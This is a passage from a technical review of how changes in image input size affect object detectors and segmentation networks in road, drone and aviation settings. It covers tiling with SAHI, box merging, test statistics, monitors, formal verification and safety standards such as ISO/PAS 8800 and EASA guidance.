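which is 50% for an object 384 pixels wide and an overlap of 128. Anything wider than 640 pixels never fits. The crossing car reaches that width at 10 metres and a 12-metre bus at 27 metres, so the nearest vehicles are the ones that slicing always cuts. A slice may then contain only the side panels of the bus, with neither end in view. The whole-frame pass is the remedy, because it shrinks an 800-pixel bus to 267 pixels.

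A detector can miss an object that fits inside a slice. If the object is at the slice's edge, some of its surroundings are cut off, and it lies close to the zero padding, which can cause blind spots. The detector may also produce a second box from a fragment of the same object in the neighbouring slice.

### Merging the boxes

SAHI removes duplicate boxes by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others whose intersection over union with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Akyon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5.

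Suppose one slice contains a whole van and the next contains 41% of it. If the two boxes have the same height, their intersection over union is 0.41, so both remain, one as a correct detection and the other as a false alarm. If the second slice contains 60% of the van instead, only the box with the higher score remains, and that may be the one around the fragment.

An 800-pixel bus centred on the overlap of two slices is detected as two fragments of 464 pixels each, which share 128 pixels. Their intersection over union is 0.16, so non-maximum suppression keeps both. Each fragment covers 58% of the bus, so if a correct detection requires 50% overlap with the true box, one fragment counts as correct and the other as a false alarm. If it requires 75%, both count as false alarms and the bus counts as missed.

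Dividing the intersection by the area of the smaller box catches fragments more reliably, because a fragment's box lies inside the whole object's box. Becker and colleagues found this the best rule for merging finished boxes. On a street, however, it could merge a child with the adult standing behind them, because the child's box may lie entirely inside the adult's. Box fusion averages overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, so a fragment can pull the result away from the object's true outline. In the same study, box fusion also merged separate objects in dense scenes.

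Becker and colleagues propose SCAHI, which combines the detector's raw predictions before selecting the final boxes. It gives predictions less weight towards a slice's inner edges, as with a Hann window. It then sums the weighted predictions on a grid of positions and object sizes and outputs one detection per peak.

Replacing only SAHI's merging step raised the average precision of four YOLO detectors by 2.3 to 4.0 points on DOTA, a collection of aerial images several thousand pixels wide. The gains were large for objects over 128 pixels. Two of the detectors supplied the same predictions to the old and new merging steps, so their gains of 4.0 and 3.1 points are accuracy that SAHI had lost in merging.

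SCAHI can also merge neighbouring objects. With a coarse grid, one detector found only 67% of the objects that overlapped another of the same kind, compared with 95% when suppression merged the detections from the same passes. A finer grid raised the 67% to 91%.

### Gains and losses by object size

Akyon and colleagues tested three convolutional detectors on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs of streets and traffic. The table shows the average precision of one of them, TOOD, with 640-pixel slices that overlap by 25%. Under the standard definitions, small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 × 96.

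| Inference | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 18.1 | 44.1 | 50.0 | 29.4 |
| Slices | 22.8 | 45.2 | 43.6 | 32.5 |
| Slices and whole image | 23.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 34.7 |

Slicing alone cost 6.4 points on large objects, and adding the whole-image pass recovered them. A second detector, VFNet, lost 2.0 points on large objects, while FCOS gained 1.3. (The abstract reports an overall gain of 6.8 points for FCOS with the whole-image pass, but the paper's table gives 5.2.)

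Overlapping the slices lowered TOOD's score on large objects from 45.2 to 43.6, which Akyon and colleagues attribute to false detections from slices inside large objects. Fine-tuning TOOD on enlarged slices and then running it only on whole images gave an overall score of 36.8. This was higher than slicing achieved without fine-tuning, so much of the benefit was available without slicing at test time.

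Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, used YOLOv5s, a convolutional detector, to look for swimmers and boats in drone images. Slicing each image into tiles instead of shrinking it to 640 pixels raised average precision from 0.35 to 0.62 but reduced the speed from 7 frames per second to 0.6. At 0.6 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would move 23 metres between frames.

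With tiling, the reported score for small objects also rose from 0.34 to 0.42, but scores fell from 0.88 to 0.75 for medium objects and from 1.00 to 0.91 for large ones. These figures may not be comparable. The overall score on shrunken images is almost equal to the score for small objects, although about 40% of the objects are medium-sized in the original images. The evaluation probably sorted objects by their size after shrinking, so "medium" meant different objects in the two tests.

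Their own method uses the drone's altitude to avoid unnecessary slices. It estimates the image width needed for recognition as

$$\hat{p} = 2h \tan\!\left(\frac{\phi}{2}\right) \sqrt{\frac{a}{A}},$$

where $h$ is the altitude, $\phi$ the camera's angle of view, $A$ the object's real area and $a$ the number of pixels it must cover. The first part is the width of ground in view, and the square root is the number of pixels needed per metre. For a person of 0.48 square metres who must cover 80 pixels, a camera with a 65-degree view at 60 metres needs 986 pixels. The program shrinks the 3,840-pixel frame to 1,152 pixels, which takes two slices across instead of eight. This raised the speed to between 1.9 and 2.6 frames per second, but overall average precision fell to between 0.48 and 0.52.

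### A larger input instead of slices

Comparing slices with a shrunken whole image mixes the effect of slicing with that of magnification. Becker and colleagues therefore compared slices with whole images at higher resolution, training a detector for each size. The table shows their results on VisDrone for YOLOv10s, which is mostly convolutional but contains attention blocks. Average precision here is the mean over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, so it can't be compared with the TOOD scores.

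| Inference | Average precision | Objects under 16 pixels | Input, megapixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 640 | 22.9 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 4.8 ms |
| Whole image, 1280 | 33.7 | 14.9 | 0.94 | 6.3 ms |
| Whole image, 2048 | 38.5 | 19.5 | 2.36 | 10.7 ms |
| SAHI, trained at 1280 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 2.37 | 36.4 ms |
| Whole image at 1280 plus tiles enlarged twofold | 35.0 | 18.5 | 9.12 | 49.9 ms |

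SAHI scores 8.6 points higher than the 640-pixel pass and 2.2 points lower than the 1280-pixel pass. VisDrone images are typically about 1,360 pixels wide, so objects in a 640-pixel slice are nearly the same size as in the 1280-pixel pass. Compared with that pass, slicing adds seams but hardly enlarges the objects, which probably explains the lower score. The 2048-pixel pass processes as many pixels as SAHI, scores 7 points higher and takes less than a third of the time.

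The enlarged tiles in the last row also scored below the 2048-pixel pass, although they magnify objects more. Objects in them appear about twice as large as in the training images, which may have reduced accuracy, and the tiles add positions where a false response can occur. All seven detectors that Becker and colleagues could train at 2048 pixels showed the same ranking. Raising the resolution also helped more than enlarging the network. YOLOv10s at 2048 pixels beat the larger YOLOv10m at 1280 by 1.7 points with slightly less computation.

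Larger inputs also helped in other detector studies from 2026, with some exceptions. *Small Object Detection in Drone Aerial Imagery with LAF-YOLOv10* (2026) reports that a larger input works better than an extra fine-grained detection layer at equal computation. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) compared input sizes of 640 and 960 pixels for 15 YOLO networks on orchard images. The larger input mostly made boxes fit better. It did not always help the networks find more objects, and only the second-smallest network size gained strongly in every generation. In *DORIE*, a benchmark of images from a motorway patrol vehicle, the best overall detector was the convolutional YOLOv8l with an unsliced input of 1120 × 1280.

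Magnification also has limits. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, the share detected fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. For originally small objects at the same apparent size, the share was 0.71. Small objects in these images are often crowded or partly hidden, and neither slicing nor a larger input changes that.

### Images too large for one training pass

On DOTA, Becker and colleagues could not train any detector above 2048 pixels because their graphics processor ran out of memory. Adding full-resolution tiles to the 2048-pixel pass, with ordinary box merging, raised YOLOv10s from 65.5 to 68.5 and FCOS from 55.0 to 60.5. With SCAHI, YOLOv10s reached 71.0, while FCOS hardly changed. The time per image for YOLOv10s rose from 28 to 134 milliseconds.

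They then shifted the input size by running the detectors trained at 2048 pixels on whole images at full resolution. YOLOv10s scored 2.1 points lower than at its training size and YOLOv11s 1.0 lower, though both differences were within the margin of error. FCOS gained 1.6 points overall, also within the margin of error, but lost 12 on objects wider than about 256 pixels. Running at full resolution makes objects larger than they were in training. An object 600 pixels wide in a 6,000-pixel image is 205 pixels wide when the image is shrunk to 2048 pixels, so the full-resolution object is about three times as wide.

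FCOS served as a control because the YOLO networks contain attention blocks, which receive a different context when the input grows. The final layers of FCOS use group normalization, which is also a global operation, although Becker and colleagues call the network purely convolutional. Its results therefore don't establish how a purely local detector would respond.

Running the detector once on the full-resolution image and once at 2048 pixels, then merging the results with SCAHI, matched the accuracy of tiles to within 0.01 points for both YOLO detectors. So the benefit came from combining two magnifications. Tiles supplied the larger one with less memory, using at most 2.5 gigabytes compared with up to 29 for the two whole-image passes.

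*YOLOv8-SMOT* (2025) deliberately trains a convolutional detector on image slices and runs it on the full-size image, which avoids the extra computation and errors of merging detections across slices. If the image keeps its original resolution, this widens the view without magnifying objects, so under the locality rule it is more likely to work than the full-resolution test on DOTA.

### Searching only part of the frame

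When objects are few, slicing spends most of its time on background. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) runs the detector only on slices that a quick first check marks as containing objects. This saves time, but an object the check misses never reaches the detector. *Increasing the Efficiency of DETR for Maritime High-Resolution Images* (2026) similarly skips sky and water, but does so inside a mostly non-convolutional detector, without slicing the image. The paper reports a sixfold speedup over the leading model, with slightly worse detection of small objects.

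On a vehicle, the region to crop is simpler to choose because distant traffic tends to appear near the middle of the frame. *Enhancing Small Object Detection in Resource-Constrained ARAS*, on assistance systems for motorcycle riders, cropped the centre of the image for the convolutional YOLOv8-nano. At an input size of 320 × 320, average precision rose by a factor of 6.67 on VisDrone and 1.27 on the driving dataset KITTI. The crop excludes the sides of the road, so the system would still need another pass to detect a car pulling out of a side street.

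The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes how software on trains can first find the track and then look for obstacles only in that region. But cropping can't add detail that the camera never recorded. A train may need 1,000 metres to stop, and at that distance a person is less than three pixels tall in the example camera's image. Enlarging the slice would only spread those pixels over a larger area, so the train needs a longer lens or a sensor with finer pixels.

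## Whether test results at one input size hold at another

Suppose an engineer has tested a road-scene segmentation network on crops of 256 × 256 pixels, and a vehicle will run it on whole frames of 720 × 1280. Labelling thousands of whole frames for a second test is expensive, so the engineer might argue that the first test is enough:

1. The weights stay the same.
2. Every operation in the network is local.
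3. Receptive fields in whole frames have the same distribution of content as those in the crops.
4. Therefore, the accuracy measured on crops carries over to whole frames.

### The argument as a theorem

Owerko, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks in Stationary Learning Tasks*, proved a version of this argument. Their network has $L$ convolutional layers with kernels of width $K$. It trains on input windows of width $A$, and the training error covers an output window of width $B$ with the same centre. The theorem assumes that the images and the correct outputs are jointly stationary, which means that shifting both by the same distance leaves their statistics unchanged. For two-dimensional images, the mean squared error $E_\infty$ over an unlimited area then satisfies

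$$E_\infty \le E + vC + \sqrt{E\,vC}, \qquad C = \frac{H^2}{B^2}\,\max\!\big(0,\; (B + LK)^2 - A^2\big).$$

$E$ is the mean squared error on the training windows, and $v$ is the mean squared value of the input. $H$ is the product of one sum per layer, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in that layer's kernel.

If $A$ is at least $B + LK$, every training window includes a full halo, so $C$ is zero and the error over the large area is no higher than on the windows. With zero padding, $A$ equals $B$ and the guarantee becomes very weak. For example, with 20 layers, kernels 3 pixels wide and windows of 256 pixels, $C$ is about $0.52\,H^2$. If each layer's absolute weights add up to 2, $H^2$ is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

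The measured effect of padding was far smaller. Owerko and colleagues trained a padded network to locate moving targets in simulated sensor images that were 128 pixels across and covered one square kilometre. They then ran it on images covering up to 25 square kilometres, and the mean squared error did not grow. A measure of the distance between the estimated and true sets of positions fell from 215 to 152 metres.

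Unlike street scenes, the simulation was designed to be uniform, so it met the stationarity assumption. Targets were equally likely to start anywhere, and their density stayed the same as the area grew. The images also included measurements from sensors up to 2 kilometres outside the area, because leaving them out would have made the edges different from the middle.

### Checking the premises

The premise about the weights is usually true, but a network also contains batch normalization constants, which come from the training crops. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports a small effect of these constants in untrained networks that had identical convolution weights and differed only in the image size used to compute the constants. Matching that size to the test size raised a score for similarity to brain activity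 by 0.006 to 0.016. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so this is weak evidence about a trained road-scene network.

Many networks include global operations, so their outputs don't depend only on a local region of the input. Even in a network without such operations, an output can depend on zero padding and on how the crop lines up with the pooling grid.

Magnifying an image breaks the premise about content, and widening the view can break it too, because road scenes are not stationary. The sky is at the top, and pedestrians whose feet are lower in the frame are closer and therefore appear larger.

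By the locality rule, a purely local network doesn't need stationarity if the test crops cover the frames evenly, but random crops don't. A pixel in the middle of a 720 × 1280 frame lies in 65,536 of the possible 256-pixel crops. A pixel in the 50th row, halfway across, lies in 12,800, and a corner pixel lies in only one. Mistakes near the edge of the frame therefore hardly affect the average over crops, even though a child stepping off the pavement may appear there.

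Test results on crops can hold for whole frames when the network is purely local, uses unpadded convolutions and outputs a value for every position, like the original U-Net. The whole frame must show a wider view at the same magnification, and the crops must cover the frames evenly and line up with the pooling grid, as in exact tiling. The test on crops then measures the same predictions that the network makes on whole frames, except at the mirrored outer border, which needs a separate test.

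### Failures per frame and per hour

Even a network that meets all these conditions can fail more often per frame than per crop. Suppose it falsely reports a pedestrian once in every 10,000 crops. A whole frame has 14 times the area of a crop, so the network gives a false alarm about once every 710 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is roughly 150 false alarms an hour, compared with about 11 if it processed 30 crops per second.

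These averages are the same whether or not the errors are independent, but passengers would notice the difference. If each false alarm lasts 10 frames, the car has about 15 separate episodes an hour instead of 150.

The network is more likely to miss at least one pedestrian when more are in view. If it has a 1% chance of missing each pedestrian, independently of the others, it will miss the pedestrian in 1% of crops that contain one, and it will miss at least one in 9.6% of frames that contain ten.

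Such misses barely lower per-pixel accuracy, especially in large frames. A pedestrian 41 pixels tall and 12 wide covers at most 492 pixels, which is 0.75% of the crop and 0.05% of the frame, so a network that misses the pedestrian completely can still label 99.95% of the frame correctly. The theorem of Owerko and colleagues has the same limitation because it bounds an average over the area.

### A test plan

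The most direct test is to run the network on the same labelled scenes at both sizes. For each labelled object, the engineer runs the network on the whole frame and on a crop of the training size. The crop contains the whole object at a random position and keeps it at the same size in pixels. The engineer then counts objects found only in the crop as losses and objects found only in the frame as gains.

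Testing a network at a range of input sizes helps locate the cause of a loss in performance. Magnification and a wider view need separate tests, since a network may tolerate one and not the other. To test a wider view, the engineer expands the crop in steps until it covers the whole frame. Moving the crop's edges by multiples of the network's total stride keeps the pooling grid in the same place on the image.

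If the output for an object stops changing once the crop contains the output's whole receptive field, a global operation is unlikely to be the cause. If the score keeps changing as the crop grows, an average over the whole map may be diluting the object's contribution, as in the traffic light example. Near the size in use, the sweep should also include one-pixel steps, because one extra row or column can change which sides receive padding.

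The engineer can also run the network on a crop and on the whole frame, then compare the outputs at the positions where both have full context. If the network is local, the outputs should differ only by rounding errors. This check resembles the tile mismatch test of Buglakova and colleagues and needs no labels, so it can cover an entire archive of recorded drives. It can't replace the labelled runs, because both outputs can be wrong in the same way.

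The engineer should also calculate recall, the share of objects found, for each object size and each part of the frame. An overall average could hide a band of the frame where the detector misses objects, like the one in Alsallakh and colleagues' traffic light detector.

These groups quickly become small. If a test has 2,000 objects split across 15 regions and four size classes, the average group has 33 objects. Even if the network finds all 33, its true miss rate for that group could still be almost 9%. Pasting the same object at every position adds objects to the small groups but makes the images less realistic.

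### What the counts can show

If a test on $n$ independent frames produces no failure, it rules out with 95% confidence every failure rate $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 0.05. For 3,000 frames, this gives

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 108 failed frames an hour. To rule out more than one an hour, the engineer would need about 320,000 independent frames without a failure. Consecutive video frames are not independent, and 3,000 of them show only 100 seconds of driving.

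The unit tested must also match the unit used in deployment. A test on 3,000 independent crops without a failure bounds the failure rate per crop. Covering a 720 × 1280 frame takes 15 crops, so even if the transfer argument holds, the bound for a whole frame is 15 times as high, or about 1.5%.

Comparing averages can hide a real loss. Suppose the network finds 1,800 of 2,000 objects in the crops and 1,770 in the whole frames, so recall falls from 90.0% to 88.5%. If these figures came from two separate sets of 2,000 objects, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

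A paired test shows what happened to each object. Suppose the whole frame lost 40 objects and gained 10. If input size made no difference, each of these 50 objects would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10, in either direction, is

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{50}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.00002.$$

The loss is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the average fell by only 1.5 points. The ten gains may not make up for it, for example if the network now detects more parked cars but misses more pedestrians.

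This calculation, known as McNemar's test, assumes that the objects are independent, so a car that the network loses in 40 consecutive frames counts as a single loss.

A test can find no significant difference between two sizes even when one is less safe. With 4 losses and 1 gain among 200 objects, recall again falls by 1.5 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.375 if losses and gains were equally likely. The engineer should set the largest acceptable loss before the test and use enough objects to rule out a larger one.

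### Confidence scores and monitors

Vehicle software often acts on a detection only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so the meaning of the confidence score matters as well as the accuracy. A network is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with $n_m$ predictions in bin $m$:

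$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\, \big| \mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m \big|.$$

A low calibration error doesn't mean the classifier is useful. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a dataset in which 60% of the examples belong to one class. A classifier that assigns this class 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two examples apart.

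There seem to be no published measurements of calibration when input size changes, but the mechanisms suggest that it would change too. When a wider view dilutes an object's score, confidence also falls. Touvron and colleagues found more large values after pooling on very small inputs, which could make a classifier overconfident while its accuracy drops.

The closest evidence concerns images that have lost detail. *Super-Resolution Analysis for Landfill Waste Classification* (2024) describes a classifier run on artificially sharpened low-resolution images. Its best decision threshold was lower for images with lower original resolution. If this also happens with other networks, a network whose threshold was chosen on sharp images would miss more objects in coarse ones.

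Some systems have an out-of-distribution monitor, which tries to flag inputs that differ from the training data. There also seem to be no published tests of whether such monitors detect a change in input size, and some common benchmarks can't test this. For example, *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) follows earlier work in shrinking all unfamiliar test images to the size of the training images, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

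Monitors can react to harmless changes. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), three monitors each rated one photograph as more familiar than 99% of a set of images from unknown categories. After a modest change in its appearance, those figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%, although the correct label and the classifier's answer stayed the same. A monitor might therefore flag a harmless change in image size, and this result does not show that it would catch a harmful one.

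Object size also affects monitors for detected boxes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) report in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that the scores of familiar objects change with the size of the box and with whether it touches the image border. In their invented example, a single threshold finds no unknown objects among the large boxes.

Their monitor compares each box only with familiar reference boxes that are in the same size class and match it in whether they touch the image border. The size classes change at 112, 224 and 448 pixels in the network's input, so magnifying the image twofold moves a 150-pixel car into another class. The comparison limits false alarms only if the new scores and the reference scores have the same distribution within a class. Changing the input size could make these distributions differ, so it would be safer to collect the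 reference boxes at the input size in use.

A simple program that compares the height and width of the array with the tested values can detect a change in input size more reliably than any of these monitors. It should also check the resizing factor, because magnification can change while the array stays the same size.

Software can also estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled deployment data. In 6,300 experiments on satellite images, *Suitability Filter* (2025) found that these estimates tended to become less accurate as the classifier performed worse. They are therefore a poor substitute for labelled tests at the new size.

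### Formal certificates

Formal verification tries to prove a property for every input in a defined range. A robustness certificate for an image $x$ of height $H$ and width $W$ states that the predicted class $f$ stays the same under small changes to the pixels:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathbb{R}^{3HW} \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a frame of 720 × 1280 has 2,764,800. A certificate for the smaller image covers a range of images that all have 150,528 values, so it doesn't cover the frame.

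*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for giving such problems to verification software. Every input has a shape made of fixed whole numbers, which the network must match. For example, the shape of one 224 × 224 image with three colour channels is [1, 3, 224, 224]. The user can declare two networks equal only if their inputs have the same shape, and doing so lets the software reuse its calculations. To prove that a crop and a frame always give matching outputs, an engineer would have to enter the same network twice, as separate networks with different input shapes.

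The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also treat each input size separately. The traffic sign benchmark contains three networks, for inputs 30, 48 and 64 pixels wide, each with its own set of properties to prove. The object detection benchmark replaces most of a YOLO detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 × 52 pixels, which have 8,112 values, about 1/340 as many as the whole frame.

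Networks that use only local operations and no padding are a partial exception. A proof about the network's output for one patch the size of the receptive field holds wherever that patch lines up with the pooling grid, in an image of any size. But the proof covers only that patch and small changes to it, and adding a global operation to the network would invalidate it.

### Running time

A detection can also come too late to be useful. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) counted the multiplications and additions that four networks need to process images from 10 × 10 to 720 × 1280 pixels. The count grew with image size for the segmentation network DeepLabv3 and the lane detector LaneNet. It stayed constant for the object detector SSD because SSD resizes every image to one size. Another object detector,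 Faster R-CNN, needed unusually many operations for some small images.

Faster R-CNN's preprocessing causes these peaks. It resizes the image so that the shorter side is 800 pixels, unless this would make the longer side exceed 1333, and then rounds both sides up to multiples of 32. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a crop of 60 × 100 pixels becomes 800 × 1344, while a frame of 720 × 1280 becomes 768 × 1344. The crop has less than 1% of the frame's pixels but takes 4% more computation. The preprocessing also magnifies the crop about 13 times and the frame hardly at all, so a change meant to save time can also alter accuracy.

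Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time, so Liu and colleagues also ran Faster R-CNN, a lane detector and a segmentation network together on driving video. When they added a program that selects important frames and regions, the lane detector's average time fell from 303 to 247 milliseconds, while Faster R-CNN's stayed at 261, as expected given that it resizes its input.

The average delay until the system had combined all three results nevertheless rose from 434 to 571 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 2 metres in the additional time. According to the paper's text, this program reduces the delay, but the paper's tables show an increase on both datasets.

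The complete system also fills in predicted results for frames that the networks skip. Its average delay was 349 milliseconds, compared with 1,989 for a version without any of these additions. The 1,989 figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 99% of that version's delays were at most 815 milliseconds and that the longest was 2,072, which would put the average below 830.

An engineer should measure a network's running time at the input size in use, while all the other networks are running. The accuracy test should count only results that arrive before the deadline, because a test that waits for every frame would count a late detection as correct.

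## Input size in safety standards and regulation

Developers of a safety-critical system present their test results in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a road-scene network, the top claim might be that the vehicle stops at stop signs. Lower claims cover the network's accuracy, its training data and its tests, and each needs its own evidence. If the accuracy claim is about whole frames but the evidence comes from crops, even good results leave a gap in the argument.

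Safety standards list what a developer has to specify, test and document, so they affect whether anyone notices that a network runs on larger images than it was trained on. The road-vehicle and aviation guidance discussed here covers input size mostly through broader requirements to define a system's inputs, document its preprocessing and control changes to the system.

### The world and the array

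An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work safely, for example town roads in daylight or light rain at up to 50 kilometres per hour. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, standardises the terms and formats for such descriptions. An *input specification* describes the array that reaches the network, for example 720 × 1280 pixels with three colour channels. Input size does not affect whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain, so a developer can change the size without revising the description of the domain.

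*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, to a road-sign detector. Hawkins distinguishes the operational design domain, called the semantic input space, from the data format, called the syntactic input space, which "can include characteristics such as size and resolution of images". This is the most explicit reference to input size in the road-vehicle guidance discussed here, but the word "can" means that developers may decide whether to include it.

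Safety analysis often starts before anyone has chosen an input size. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains that the operational design domain determines what can appear in a driving scenario, and therefore which class labels the network must have. A developer can learn from the domain that the network needs a label for cyclists, but not how many pixels a cyclist will cover. The same paper notes that early analyses under the older road-vehicle standards can use scenarios without parameter values.

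### Duties under ISO/PAS 8800

The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. An input size shift is a malfunction if a faulty update halves the frame, and a functional insufficiency if the developer deliberately runs the network on whole frames and it misses more pedestrians there. Different teams may analyse the two, and both could miss an input size shift. Hawkins's example covers only insufficiencies and leaves systematic faults in the execution platform to others.

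ISO doesn't set detailed product requirements for AI in vehicles, because the technology has too many uses and changes too quickly. Instead, ISO offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. A general limit on changes in input size would make little sense, because a network's tolerance for them depends so much on its architecture.

Several of the requirements that Hawkins lists nevertheless apply to input size:

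- The developer has to define the input space in enough detail to begin the safety work.
- Test cases have to verify the safety requirements within the specified input space.
- The developer has to identify differences between the development environment and the target environment and evaluate their effect on safety.
- If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developer has to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

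*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using the input space definition as one source of the AI safety requirements.

If the developer's input specification includes images of 720 × 1280 pixels, a test on 256-pixel crops doesn't cover the specified input space unless the safety case contains a sound argument that the results transfer to the larger size. A reviewer has much less basis for objecting to the same test if the specification omits image size.

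Hawkins also lists standard methods for choosing test cases, including dividing inputs into classes whose members should behave alike, testing some from each class, and testing at the boundaries between classes. For input size, the classes are not obvious. A ResNet pads inputs of 256 and 257 pixels differently even though they look equivalent, so a developer has to know the architecture to see the boundary.

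### A requirement in metres and its size in pixels

The sign detector must detect and correctly locate stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres of the vehicle. Hawkins derives this requirement from braking distances and an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The requirement implies a number of pixels, though it doesn't state one.

Suppose the sign is 0.75 metres wide and the camera is the 720 × 1280 one from earlier sections, with a focal length of 960 pixels. At 80 metres the sign is

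$$\frac{960 \times 0.75}{80} = 9 \text{ pixels}$$

wide. At a steady speed, the frames are evenly spaced along the approach, so the permitted 5% of misses cover 4 of the 80 metres. If the detector misses only the most distant views, it has to find the sign reliably from 76 metres, where it is 9.5 pixels wide. The YOLO detector that Becker and colleagues tested on drone images found only about half of all objects near that size. That is a rough guide to road signs at best, but it suggests that the developer should compare the requirement with the input size before training anything.

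The example's robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, a list Hawkins calls simplified. All six are conditions in the scene, so a detector could pass tests for all of them at a single input size.

Image size matters in the part about data. The training images came from German roads and from a different camera than the one on the vehicle. Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras perform comparably and their images have identical resolution. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that objects appear the same size. A camera with the same number of pixels and half the focal length would show the sign only 4.5 pixels wide at 80 metres. But according to a footnote, the images should represent the vehicle's type of camera and its mounting position, which a careful reader would take to include the lens.

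The detector's starting weights came from an autonomous truck, which was justified by the similarity of the driving scenes the two vehicles encounter. This justification also leaves out the size and magnification of the images, which could have been different on the truck. In this case, further training and testing on the new images would probably expose a serious mismatch.

### Aviation guidance

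The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024, treats a trained model and its pre- and post-processing as one unit, the AI/ML constituent. Resizing images, cutting them into tiles and merging the detected boxes are therefore part of the constituent. A developer who changes the overlap between tiles has changed the constituent, even if the network is the same.

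Under one objective in the paper, applicants should define and document how they preprocess training data. The paper's examples include binning, which combines a cluster of pixels into one, and cropping out irrelevant parts of an image. Both can change the input size. Binning in 2 × 2 clusters, for example, halves an image's height and width. After each preprocessing step, applicants should make sure the data still meet the data quality requirements.

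The guidance applies only to models that are frozen at the time of approval, but freezing the weights doesn't fix the input size.

EASA uses two terms where road-vehicle engineers often use one. The operational domain sets out the operating conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain refines them for the AI/ML constituent to constrain the data used in training and operation. EASA's operational design domain is therefore closer to the input array than the one in Hawkins's example. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) goes further, starting from the parameters of the data and the categories of data that a system can encounter, in contrast to the car industry's scenario-based approach. Those parameters could include the apparent size of objects.

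A dataset completeness check that leaves out input size can miss a change in how large objects appear to the network. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into cells by operating parameters, such as altitude, and counting the data points in each cell. Suppose a runway detector's cells depend on distance. A runway 45 metres wide, photographed from 3 kilometres with a focal length of 1,920 pixels, is about 29 pixels wide. If preprocessing halves the image's width and height, the runway shrinks to about 14 pixels, but the photograph stays in the 3-kilometre cell. The counts don't change, so the dataset looks equally complete.

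Defining cells by the runway's width in pixels would show the change, as would statistically comparing the widths in training and in operation. EASA recommends such comparisons for simple features like brightness, but warns that simple features alone may describe images too shallowly.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn operational assumptions for the whole system into the documents and evidence that the learning process needs. Input size in pixels is one example, because it depends on the runway's width, the required distance and the lens.

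EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases, amended the EU's basic aviation regulation through Article 108. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August. The draft adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning.

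In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of the version and settings of every part, in the evidence for a system. It also lists change management as a matter for authorities to consider, and suggests that they ask what validation evidence exists and whether it covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. For a camera-based system, it would also help to ask what input size the developer used when collecting that evidence.

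### Replacing a camera

Suppose a manufacturer has a safety case for a sign detector that runs on whole frames of 720 × 1280 pixels. To recognise signs from further away, the manufacturer switches to a camera with the same angle of view but twice as many pixels in each direction, 1440 × 2560. The focal length doubles to 1,920 pixels. The operational design domain and the requirement to find signs within 80 metres stay the same.

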